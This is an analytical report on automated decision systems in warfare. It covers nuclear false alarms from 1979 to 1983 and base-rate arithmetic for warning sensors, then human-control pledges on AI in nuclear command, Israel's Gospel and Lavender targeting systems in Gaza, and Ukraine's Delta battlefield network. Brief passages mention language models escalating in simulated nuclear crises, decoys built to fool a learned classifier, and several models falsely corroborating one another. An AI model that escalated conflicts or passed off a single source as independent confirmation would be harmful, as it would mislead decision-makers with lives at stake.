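On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Software that simulated such an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow fed the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and many accounts still repeat this. The National Security Archive calls that explanation a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

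The picture was convincing because its designers had meant it to look like a real attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes how the missiles appeared to be heading for command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, as they would in an all-out strike. A single error at NORAD sent the same picture to SAC and the Pentagon at the same moment, which made a local fault seem unlikely.

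Ten fighters took off, the crews of about 1,000 Minuteman missile silos went on alert, and the president's airborne command post left the ground without the president. The alarm ended after officers checked the raw data from satellites, which could detect launches almost anywhere on Earth, and from radars, which could detect warheads once they had risen over the horizon. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that neither showed any sign of an attack.

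Accounts differ on how quickly this check worked. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that six minutes after the first response, the satellites had failed to confirm the attack. According to a National Security Archive headline, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". If the second account is right, the command responsible for checking the alarm believed it for longer than the president would have had to decide.

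Brzezinski's story is the best-known part of the episode. As the later CIA director Robert Gates retold it, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Notes that Odom wrote at the time, which became public in 2020, raise doubts about this account, and Brzezinski may have merged two false alarms in his memory. The account is still useful as a source for the three to seven minutes the president had to decide, but it is weak evidence of how close Carter came to a decision.

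### June 1980: random twos

The second alarm is much better documented. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described it to Carter within days, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). A small computer at NORAD converted warning data into messages for the other command centres. It should have sent a string of zeroes when there were no missiles to report, but on 3 June it began to put twos among them.

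The screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC had ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, a precaution it took even on doubtful data so that the bombers could escape if the warning was real. After six minutes its screen showed 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed none until the twelfth minute, when 200 appeared. Soon afterwards it showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already. The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference, which officers then upgraded to a threat assessment. Although the conference was meant to find out whether the alarm was real, Pacific Command launched its own airborne command post because the conference was taking place.

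The command centres' screens also carried direct indications from the radars and satellites, and these were blank, which helped expose the error. Brown wrote that the duty officers therefore knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. NORAD's own display, which received its data by a route that bypassed the faulty computer, never showed any false missiles. The numbers were also suspicious because they jumped about and matched no plausible plan of attack.

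Even so, the conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later. The officers had the right answer early, but formally closing the matter took them longer than the flight of a land-based missile, which is about half an hour.

Engineers installed a software change to detect the fault if it recurred. When it did, on 6 June, the change failed to identify it immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD declared that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended within 17 minutes. The Pentagon eventually blamed a 46-cent chip, although NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then issued procedures for confirming warnings and restricted the movement of forces in response to "generated threat data", according to the National Security Archive.

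As one of Brown's repairs, NORAD switched to a backup computer that sent every command centre the same information. This removed the faulty part but made it harder to detect errors by comparing screens. On 3 June, the first sign of trouble was that SAC's screen showed 200 missiles while the others showed none. With identical feeds, a new error could have appeared everywhere at once, as it had in November. Brown also set up permanent voice circuits so that the centres could identify false displays quickly.

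Brown told Carter that another malfunction might cause another false alert, but that the people reading the data would prevent any irreversible step. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought Brown's confidence in human checks was too optimistic. He argued that the same faults could have escalated much further during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, and that officials who blamed a chip or a tape avoided asking whether they had designed the system badly.

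### September 1983: five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He told them it was false. Soviet investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust.

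When Petrov reported the alarm as false, no second sensor had contradicted the satellites. Soviet ground radars could not yet have detected missiles launched from the American Midwest. They confirmed his judgement some minutes later, when they detected nothing. He made the report because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles and knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. He later said he had been far from sure.

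His superiors had reasons to believe the alarm. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, and relations with Washington were very bad. The KGB's main objective since 1981 had been not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov (National Security Archive, 2018). Petrov rejected the false alarm because it did not match what he expected an attack to look like. Expectation also affected judgement on the Vincennes, where the crew strongly expected an attack and misreported a correct display. Petrov was right, but an officer with the same expectation would also have dismissed a real attack that began with five missiles.

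### What one alarm is worth

An invented example shows why a second source matters so much. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 10,000. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet nights, or about once in three years. Over ten million nights there would be 1,000 attacks, and the system would detect 990 of them. It would also give 9,999 false alarms on the other nights. The chance that any one alarm means an attack is

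990 / (990 + 9,999) = 0.09

or about 9%. The system is very accurate, yet ten of its eleven alarms are false because attacks are so rare.

A second system of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first's, would confirm about 980 of the 990 detected attacks but repeat only about 10 of the 9,999 false alarms. If both systems sound, the chance of an attack is 980 / (980 + 10), or 99%. If only the first sounds, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,000. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended because the satellites and radars did not confirm them.

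Suppose instead that the second system is a different program that reads the same satellite data. It confirms nearly every real attack the first one detects, but it also repeats 95% of the false alarms, because sunlight that triggers a false alarm in one program usually does so in the other. The chance of an attack when both sound is 990 / (990 + 9,499), or 9.4%. The second alarm adds less than half a percentage point, although an officer who sees both might well feel twice as sure. A better program that repeated only half of the first one's false alarms would raise the figure to about 17%, still far below 99%.

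American warning officers call the use of two kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology". An infrared satellite and a radar rely on different physics, so clouds that cause a false reading in one should not cause one in the other. The two readings must also stay independent until they reach the person interpreting them. In November 1979 the sensors were working properly, but the error occurred later, in computers that supplied every screen.

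The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which nobody can measure. A chance of one in 10,000 per night would mean an attack about every 27 years on average, and the true chance in peacetime is presumably much lower.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% |
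| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% |

Even two independent alarms may deserve disbelief in calm times, while a single alarm from the same equipment may seem conclusive in a severe crisis, which supports Sagan's point about political tension. Petrov's reasoning also fits the arithmetic. The crisis figure of 91% corresponds to odds of about 10:1 in favour of an attack. If one real attack in a hundred would open with only five missiles, but half of all malfunctions would show so few, those odds fall fiftyfold to 1:5, a probability of about 17%.

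### The case for AI in warning and planning

Governments publish very little about how AI performs in nuclear warning, so the arguments for and against using it rest mostly on reasoning and past false alarms. The main argument for it is that it could give leaders more time to decide. A program might recognise a launch from a fainter heat signal, or match satellite and radar tracks in seconds. If it cut the assessment from four minutes to one, a president would have eight minutes to decide instead of five, and could use the extra time to wait for radar data.

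Software could also catch errors that tired people miss. Six days before the alarm of 3 June 1980, the same faulty component had put 2,020 missiles on SAC's screen for six seconds. NORAD began an investigation, but the component stayed in service. A monitoring program could have compared every message with the sensor data behind it and blocked any that reported missiles no sensor had detected. This would not have needed advanced AI. But engineers tried a simple fix that missed the next error, which is some reason to use a program that looks for anything unusual instead of one known fault.

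In planning, AI could quickly work out which forces had survived a strike and what they could still do. A president who trusted that calculation would have less reason to launch on a warning alone, because retaliation would still be possible after the first warheads had landed. This may be the most valuable use, since it would ease the deadline that makes false alarms dangerous. But it would also give software a large part in drawing up the president's options, and language models have escalated in some simulated nuclear crises.

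But faster analysis may not give leaders more time. Speakers at the 2026 Nuclear Ban Forum warned that AI in defence systems could leave decision-makers less time to weigh options and defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). If one country shortens the time it needs to launch, its rival may feel obliged to decide sooner. The three minutes saved in assessment would help only if commanders reserved them for the president, which the software cannot guarantee.

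### Rare events, spoofing and false corroboration

Machine-learning models learn from examples, but there are no data from a real large-scale nuclear attack. Satellites record many missile tests and space launches, so a model could learn to recognise a launch very well. Judging whether several launches amount to an attack is harder, and developers would have to train the model for this on simulations. In the false alarm of November 1979, warning displays showed a simulated attack, which a model trained on simulations might have rated as a nearly perfect match for a real one.

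The same shortage limits testing. To be 95% confident that a system gives false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of nights, testers would need about 3,000 quiet nights without an alarm, or roughly eight years. They could shorten the wait by replaying old recordings. To be equally confident that the system detects 99% of attacks, they would have to see it catch about 300 in a row, and no recordings of attacks exist. A government could therefore establish the worked example's 99% figure for a real system only by simulation.

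An enemy could also deceive the system. Someone who broke into the network could insert false tracks, and someone who knew how a model classified heat signals could build decoys that trigger it or disguise a launch so that it goes undetected. A third party might use such deception to start a war between two others. Older systems were open to deception too, but engineers could tighten written criteria such as the Patriot's more easily than they could correct a learned model.

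False corroboration may be the most serious of these dangers, because it defeats the check that worked in 1979 and 1980. For example, one model at a warning centre might analyse satellite data and report an attack. A second model in the capital, given the same data and the first model's report, might produce the same result. A third could then summarise both reports for the leader as "confirmed by multiple systems". Each statement would be accurate in a sense, but all of them would rely on data from a single sensor.

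A false alarm can also seem to be confirmed by the other side's reaction to it. In 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials what would happen if Soviet officers detected the American alert and raised their own, which American sensors would then detect. The National Security Archive quotes an unnamed official who hoped that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards but would give no assurance against such a "chain reaction". If a fusion program treated the Soviet alert as new evidence of an attack, it would be treating a result of its own mistake as confirmation. Staff officers could make the same error, but more slowly, and the delay might give radars time to show that no attack was under way.

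### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom use broader wording that covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on nuclear command, control and communications, quotes both.

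US officials have described the requirement for human control over nuclear weapons in two ways since Biden left office. In October 2025 the US delegation in Geneva promised a "human in the loop" (a person who must approve) for actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. In February 2026 a senior defence official told The Washington Post that the policy was a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". The second description does not include actions that inform the president's decisions. The official may simply have been giving a newspaper a short answer, since the Pentagon did not announce any change of policy.

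Under section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, AI must not undermine nuclear safeguards, the authentication of orders, or the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The section is labelled a "sense of Congress" in its heading, a form that usually expresses an opinion and creates no enforceable duty. The items on authentication and human action concern what happens after the president has decided, so only the general reference to safeguards might apply to warnings received before that decision.

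The General Assembly adopted its resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not independently initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons. The resolution is not binding. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the text or abstained.

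France, Israel, North Korea and the United States voted against the resolution at the committee stage. France's vote seems odd because its own promise about the information behind a decision goes at least as far as the resolution's. The most likely explanation is that nuclear-armed states will state such a principle themselves but don't want the Assembly to set terms for their arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to a wider objection to global rules on AI.

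In 2026 more governments endorsed human control, but the nuclear powers accepted no new obligation. The five oldest nuclear powers belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose review conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). On 19 October India told the Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). In November Mexico, which had proposed the 2025 resolution, was still campaigning for the same principle to cover all weapons of mass destruction (foreign minister's remarks reported in La Razón, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, 2026).

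In a December declaration, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons named early-warning systems, as well as command and control, among the areas where AI could increase the danger. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reported that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference.

### Does human control cover the warning?

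In all three false alarms, people had full control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so nothing that happened would have broken the promise Biden and Xi made. If Carter had believed the screens in November 1979 and ordered a launch, that would also have been a human decision. A promise that covers only the decision therefore permits a system in which AI selects, fuses and summarises all the information the leader receives.

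Even the narrow promise of human control prevents a government from replacing launch officers with software. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could start a semi-automatic retaliation if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, but a few officers in a bunker still had to send the final launch command. The promise keeps in place people who can refuse, as Petrov in effect did. He could refuse because his display showed five missiles, which he knew was strange. A display that showed only "attack, high confidence" would have given him much less reason to doubt the warning.

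The British and French wording covers the warning system because it refers to "informing". Its weak points are the words "critical" and "involvement", which the governments have not defined in public. Suppose a program fuses satellite and radar data and reports a 97% chance of attack, and an officer confirms the report within a minute and telephones the president's staff. A person has then been involved in informing the president, but if the screen did not show that the radars had detected nothing, the officer had no way to find the error.

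A ban on all AI in warning systems would go too far, because it would exclude even a program that checked messages for random twos like those a faulty chip produced in June 1980. A more useful commitment would require at least one route from the sensors to the duty officer that bypassed any model, and a display that showed satellite and radar detections separately. NORAD's officers had roughly this arrangement in 1980, though it may not have been planned as a safeguard against chip failure.

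## Israel's target-recommendation systems in Gaza

In the Gaza war that began in October 2023, Israel's military used two target-recommendation systems in particular. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and sites. Lavender, according to officers who used it, rates people by how likely they are to be militants. In both cases a person formally makes the decision. One Israeli intelligence officer said that he approved dozens of computer-selected targets a day.

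Anonymous officers gave the most detailed accounts. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 with the Hebrew site Local Call, draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. *‘Lavender’* (2024), Transcend Media Service's reprint of the magazine's second investigation, draws on six officers who served in the war. The military rejects the main claims in these accounts in IDF (2024), which it updated in October 2026.

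### How the systems find targets

In earlier campaigns in Gaza, the Israeli air force ran short of targets. In 2019 the army set up a targeting directorate with hundreds of staff to build a bank of them before the next war. According to *Israel’s Targeting AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, the directorate combines drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and data on how individuals and groups move. The Gospel system reportedly turns this material into target locations for brigades and divisions. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in May 2021 the machine produced 100 a day.

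The officers said Lavender's developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it learned which features they had in common. They said it then looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a machine of this kind without naming Lavender. Its examples of incriminating features include changing phones every few months and belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

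A person whose rating passed a threshold became a potential target. Ordinary people can share the features used in the rating, and the officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, rescue workers, militants' relatives and people with the same name and nickname as a militant. A senior officer whom the investigation calls B. said that mistakes were common when a militant had given his phone to a son or brother. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the team had counted some civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives" in the training data. If so, Lavender was trained to flag people like them, and some of its apparent mistakes correctly reproduced the team's labels.

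### From a listing to a strike

The officers described roughly this sequence for a suspected junior militant. An officer checked that the person was a man, often by listening to his voice, because the militant groups have no women in their military wings. Officers then entered his name in tracking software, such as "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when he was at home. They compared an estimate of the civilians in the house with the number they had permission to kill, and chose a bomb, usually an unguided one. The air force then struck the house.

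The number of civilian deaths permitted depended on the target's rank. One officer put the limit for a junior militant at 20 civilians and another at 15. B. said that the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again. The army reportedly accepted more than 100 civilian deaths when targeting some senior commanders.

Software also estimated how many civilians were in each house. It took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half the neighbourhood had left, it counted five people in a house with ten residents. The officers said nobody watched the house to check the estimate, because that would have taken time.

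This estimate can be correct for a neighbourhood as a whole but wrong for every house in it. Suppose that ten houses hold ten people each and half of the 100 residents leave. The 50 who stay crowd into two houses for safety, 25 in each. The program's estimate is five people per house, which gives the correct total of 50. But eight houses are empty, and a strike on either of the other two would endanger 25 people, not the estimated five. One officer said that his unit had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

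Human Rights Watch (2024) also concluded that Israel's digital tools appear to rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Its evidence included data on Gaza residents that the military had published online, apparently by mistake.

Information also went out of date between the alert and the strike. In one case an officer understood that the target was at home at eight in the evening, and the air force bombed the building at three in the morning. By then the man had moved out with his family, but two other families were inside. The officers said the army had also stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior targets. This saved time, but it removed the step most likely to show that a listing or an estimate had been wrong.

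### Conflicting accounts of human review

The military's description differs from the officers' on almost every point that concerns human judgement.

| Question | The officers' account | The military's account |
|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A system that rates people and marks them as targets | A database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack |
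| Who identifies a target? | In effect the software, for suspected junior militants | An analyst, whose finding an authorised intelligence officer must approve |
| How thorough is the check? | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target is a man | An independent examination of the evidence, with no time given |
| How do officers weigh harm to civilians? | Against a fixed number for all junior targets | Separately for each strike |

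B. gave the figure of 20 seconds when describing his own work. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The investigation also reports that the army gave blanket permission to rely on Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found 90% correct.

Newspaper coverage provides limited independent corroboration of +972's story. *‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) reported the same story in the Guardian on the same day, but +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024), so the two reports rest largely on the same witnesses. A separate New York Times report from October 2023 supports one part of the story. It described a system that used mobile phones to estimate how many people had left northern Gaza, and quoted an Israeli general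 who said the system was not perfect.

*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the law blog Opinio Juris, finds the two sides' accounts partly consistent. Both say that software examines the data first and a person second, so they mostly dispute what the person's review involved. The military describes its rules, which require an analyst to examine the basis for any suggestion, while B. describes what he did in a particular period. Officers under pressure can ignore a strict rule, so the rule's text doesn't show whether they followed it. But some of the claims directly contradict each other. The military says its procedures forbid strikes on whole categories of people without individual assessment, while the officers describe such strikes.

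The military has also gone from advertising its systems' speed to playing it down. In November 2023 its spokesperson said that Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". In its later account, the military says that neither system can generate targets on its own. These statements are compatible if "produce" meant "propose". According to The Conversation, the military told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database". In a 2023 lecture, however, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that was more than a database, because it ranked people by their likeness to known militants. He did not name Lavender.

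The officers' testimony also has weaknesses. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war. If that is right, most of that bombing came before the blanket permission to rely on Lavender. Six people's accounts also cannot show how common a practice was across an army. Still, B.'s account of his own conduct is fairly credible, because he was defending the system as much as accusing it. He said it had "proven itself", and that he trusted it more than he would trust a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

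### What the reported figures would mean

The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. The military denies that such a list of targets existed. If it did exist, 10% of the names were wrong and somebody spent 20 seconds on each, then

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 wrong listings

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

One officer could complete 206 hours of review in 26 eight-hour days, and ten officers could finish in under three days. These figures are based on the number of people listed, not the number killed. The army did not strike everyone on the list, and it would not have needed to review people it never planned to strike.

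The estimate of 3,700 wrong listings is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, chance alone would make anything from about 2,400 to 5,000 plausible. The definition of a militant matters more. If the people who checked the sample counted rescue workers as Hamas operatives, as was reportedly done in the training data, they would have marked some wrong names as right. The sample included only people whom Lavender had selected, so it could not show how many militants the system had missed.

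The 20-second check would have removed few of these errors. It could catch a woman on the list, but not a man using his brother's old phone. A proper review would have taken much longer, but might have been feasible. At half an hour per name, 37,000 names need 18,500 hours, which 200 people working ten hours a day could finish in a little over nine days. The targeting directorate had hundreds of staff, although they had other work. One officer defended the short check by saying that junior militants did not justify the manpower. The lack of time therefore partly reflected a decision about which mistakes were worth preventing. Researchers have used an experiment with Israeli personnel to study whether a longer look would have made officers more willing to overrule the software.

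### The threshold as a command decision

B. said that on days when the army ran out of targets with high enough ratings, it attacked at a lower threshold, and that his superiors were shouting for more targets. He said the total of 37,000 was a peak, because the number depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army set the bar low, the list filled with police officers and civil defence workers.

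Lowering a threshold usually adds names that are worse than the average. Suppose that a cutoff of 80 lists 20,000 people, of whom 5%, or 1,000, are wrong. A cutoff of 70 then raises the list to 37,000, of whom 10%, or 3,700, are wrong. The change has added 17,000 names and 2,700 mistakes:

2,700 / 17,000 = 0.16

An officer working through the new names would therefore come across an error in about one case in six, even though a briefer could accurately describe the whole list as 90% correct. Checking a sample from the old list would not reveal the higher error rate among the new names.

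The cutoff also implies how much weight is given to wrongly listing a civilian compared with missing a militant. The rule for the drone's detection program in the bridge example, p > F / (F + M), applies here if p is the probability that a person is a militant, F is the harm of wrongly listing a civilian and M is the harm of leaving out a militant. If the rating were a true probability, a cutoff of 90 would mean that one wrong listing counted as much as nine missed militants. At a cutoff of 70, it would count as much as about 2.3, roughly a quarter of the earlier weight. Few commanders would announce such a change, but someone can make it by typing a new number. Lavender's rating may not be a probability, in which case the person who sets the cutoff does not know what weight they have given to civilians.

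This choice is no longer visible when a name reaches the reviewing officer. He sees a man the system has listed and an estimate of five civilians in the house, against a limit of 15. Because the estimate is below the limit, the strike looks acceptable. To question it, he would have to ask who had chosen the cutoff, why the limit was 15 and how the program had calculated that half the residents had left. Junior people can also make the decisions behind these numbers. One officer said that he had added about 1,200 targets to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped, and that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision.

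The law article *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* traces this reliance on numbers from the Vietnam War to current AI systems. It argues that officers must do everything their duties of care and precaution require before and during any weighing of civilian harm against military gain. On that view, officers who could find out who was in the house should have done so before comparing five with 15.

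One advantage of an explicit numerical threshold is that the system can leave a record of who changed it and when, whereas nobody can reconstruct the private standards of many tired analysts. An army could make each change as visible as any other order by requiring a senior commander to sign it and state the error rate they expect among the added names.

### Volume and restraint

The legal scholars Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany raise an objection that applies even if every target is lawful, so better review would not answer it. The laws of war forbid some attacks and permit others, but they do not oblige anyone to attack. They argue that producing targets so quickly and in such large numbers threatens what they call the principle of restraint. In a summary for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument, not an empirical finding. The pair also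 make a moral case against autonomous weapons in *Programmed to Obey* (Shereshevsky and Shany, 2025).

The officers' account of earlier wars suggests that the work required for each target may have helped limit attacks. To attack one person at home, an officer had to confirm that he was a senior militant, find his address and learn when he was there. The officers said the army reserved such attacks for senior commanders because the strikes often killed whole families and it wanted to keep them proportionate. Staff could check each case individually when the list held only a few dozen people, but not when the army widened it in 2023 to include tens of thousands of junior fighters, so the army turned to software. Software that does most of this work in seconds removes the practical limit on the number of targets, although the law has not changed.

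The pace of strikes did rise sharply, as figures that +972 Magazine collected show.

| Campaign in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

By mid-December 2023 the total had passed 22,000, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

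Shereshevsky and Shany propose stricter rules on proportionality. The existing rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and armies apply it to one attack at a time. If a commander accepts five civilian deaths for each junior militant, ten strikes may kill 50 civilians and 5,000 strikes may kill 25,000, yet each strike passes the same test. A stricter rule could lower the harm that a commander may accept for a minor target, or require him to consider harm from earlier strikes. It would replace the practical limit that staff time used to set with a legal one. It would still depend on honest estimates, since even a limit of five would have allowed a strike on either of the crowded houses in the example above.

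One reply to the argument is that commanders' policy caused the destruction, and considerable evidence supports it. Gospel was already in use in 2021, when Israel struck fewer targets per day than it had in 2012. The policy changed after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, when the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. Two days after the attack, the army's spokesperson said that the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". Half of the 2,687 targets the army struck in the first five days were "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, which intelligence sources said it bombed mainly to put pressure on civilians. B.'s account also supports this reply. He said that attacking became really difficult when the casualty limit fell to five, although the software was still producing names.

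Policy and software also depended on each other. An order to attack tens of thousands of junior militants at home would have had little effect if officers could prepare only a few dozen cases. The officers said that the army turned to automation because it had widened the target list, but commanders may have been more willing to widen it because they knew automation was available.

It is also unknown whether Israel would have destroyed less without the systems. The air force might have run out of targets, as sources said it had after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. Or it might have bombed more high-rises, which needed little intelligence work. A former intelligence official said that every building in Gaza had some link to Hamas, so anyone who wanted to could turn a high-rise into a target. The military claims that Gospel reduced harm to civilians, which may be true compared with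 bombing whole districts on poorer information. To test that claim, investigators would need to know which strikes began with a software suggestion and what analysts would have proposed without it. A stricter proportionality rule could be adopted without this information, because it would limit the civilian deaths a commander could accept whether a person or a program had found the target.

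## Live battlefield data and senior command in Ukraine

The Israeli systems gave officers targets to approve. Delta, the Ukrainian military's main command software, gives a company commander and the General Staff much the same live map and drone video. It also carries reports and strike orders. A general can now watch a squad cross a field and tell it where to go next, instead of waiting for several headquarters to pass up news of its movement.

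### What Delta collects and who can see it

A volunteer group called Aerorozvidka started Delta in 2016 as a digital map of enemy positions, and the defence ministry took it over in 2023, according to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS. In August 2025, the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, signed a decree extending Delta to every level of the armed forces, Janes reported.

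Delta combines video from drones and fixed cameras with satellite images, radio intercepts and scouts' reports. Troops add more than 8 million objects to the map each month, and the system carries over 75,000 video streams a day, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Troops logged about 200,000 drone strikes in June 2026, or one for every 40 new objects, so someone still has to choose which objects matter.

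Soldiers can use Delta on a phone or tablet. Each object comes with a classification, an image and details of its source, so a user can contact the person who reported it. CSIS describes different permissions for each level of command, and the owner of a video stream decides who may watch it. *Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations*, an Australian Army research article, reports that in practice units upload almost all their drone feeds to a common system, where anyone with the right credentials can open them. Its British author observed Ukrainian forces periodically over three years.

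In early 2026 a module called Mission Control replaced paper reports on drone flights. Its figures reach every level from battalion to the General Staff and the ministry within minutes, according to the ministry's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*. Such reports used to pass up the chain of command, so the change removes several of the steps at which the report in the bridge example lost detail.

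AI adds a new filter to live video. The Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* explains that users pick feeds by unit, place and mission, while a platform called Avengers scans the connected video in the background. The ministry claims that Avengers identifies 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video, in about 2.2 seconds each. Shmyhal gave similar figures in UNITED24 Media's *AI-Powered Battle Network Ukraine’s DELTA Fully Deployed* and said that night detection was still in development. These are official figures, and a detection rate alone does not show how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank. Crews must find the other 30% themselves, probably in feeds they watch less closely because the software is scanning them.

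### From a sighting to a strike

Méheut and Konovalova (2026), in *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, describe one sighting from an underground command post. Software there draws coloured frames on the drone video, using orange when friend and foe are hard to tell apart. A frame flashed red around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates, which marked him with a diamond on the map of every unit in the area, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first missed. The officer then sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams in two other units.

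A person decided to put the soldier on the map after software found him. Commanders can also use the map to assign a strike to a particular unit, through a module that Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI war room just got real* (2025) calls Target Hub.

Artillery has changed in a similar way. A company that wanted artillery support used to send its request up through battalion and perhaps brigade, and an observer near the front corrected the fire. Most Ukrainian batteries have replaced the observer with a drone team. If the brigade's staff see a target on any unit's feed, they can tell a battery to open that feed, fire, and use the video to correct its aim. A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that the time from a report to the first shell had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five, though this is one officer's estimate. A truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour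 travels ten kilometres in 20 minutes and two kilometres in four minutes.

### Two predictions about mission command

Under mission command, a commander sets the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it. The Modern War Institute's *Data Defeat* quotes US Army doctrine that this approach "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution". Its central tool is the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose, key tasks and end state. Soldiers two levels below the commander should be able to remember it.

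The practice developed in the 19th-century Prussian army, where units lost contact with headquarters soon after a battle began. If they waited for instructions whenever the plan failed, the whole force stopped. Oleksandr Kosynskyi, chief sergeant of Ukraine's armed forces, gave a similar reason in ArmyInform's *A Commander does not need a detailed order* (2025), saying that circumstances change faster than orders can travel. He added that the philosophy still needed time, education and a new type of officer to become established in Ukraine.

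Live data weakens this reason for mission command, because headquarters can now see a change almost as soon as it happens. Optimists predict that junior leaders will act alone more often, since they can see what their neighbours are doing without asking. Pessimists predict that senior officers will use the same data to direct small units from a screen, and both can happen in the same army.

### A company post with six people

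The best evidence for the optimists comes from *Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations*, which compares visits to three company command posts. In 2021 a Western post followed its battle mainly by scheduled radio reports and a map board. In March 2024 another post from the same country had far more digital equipment, but it was also much larger and in almost constant contact with its subordinates. In February 2024 a Ukrainian post had comparable information with six people and very little radio traffic.

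The difference came from how the units were connected. The Ukrainian company could open its neighbours' drone feeds, so it could adjust its decisions to theirs without going through a higher headquarters. Three visits by one observer are too few to show how common this is, and according to the article, it varies a good deal between Ukrainian units.

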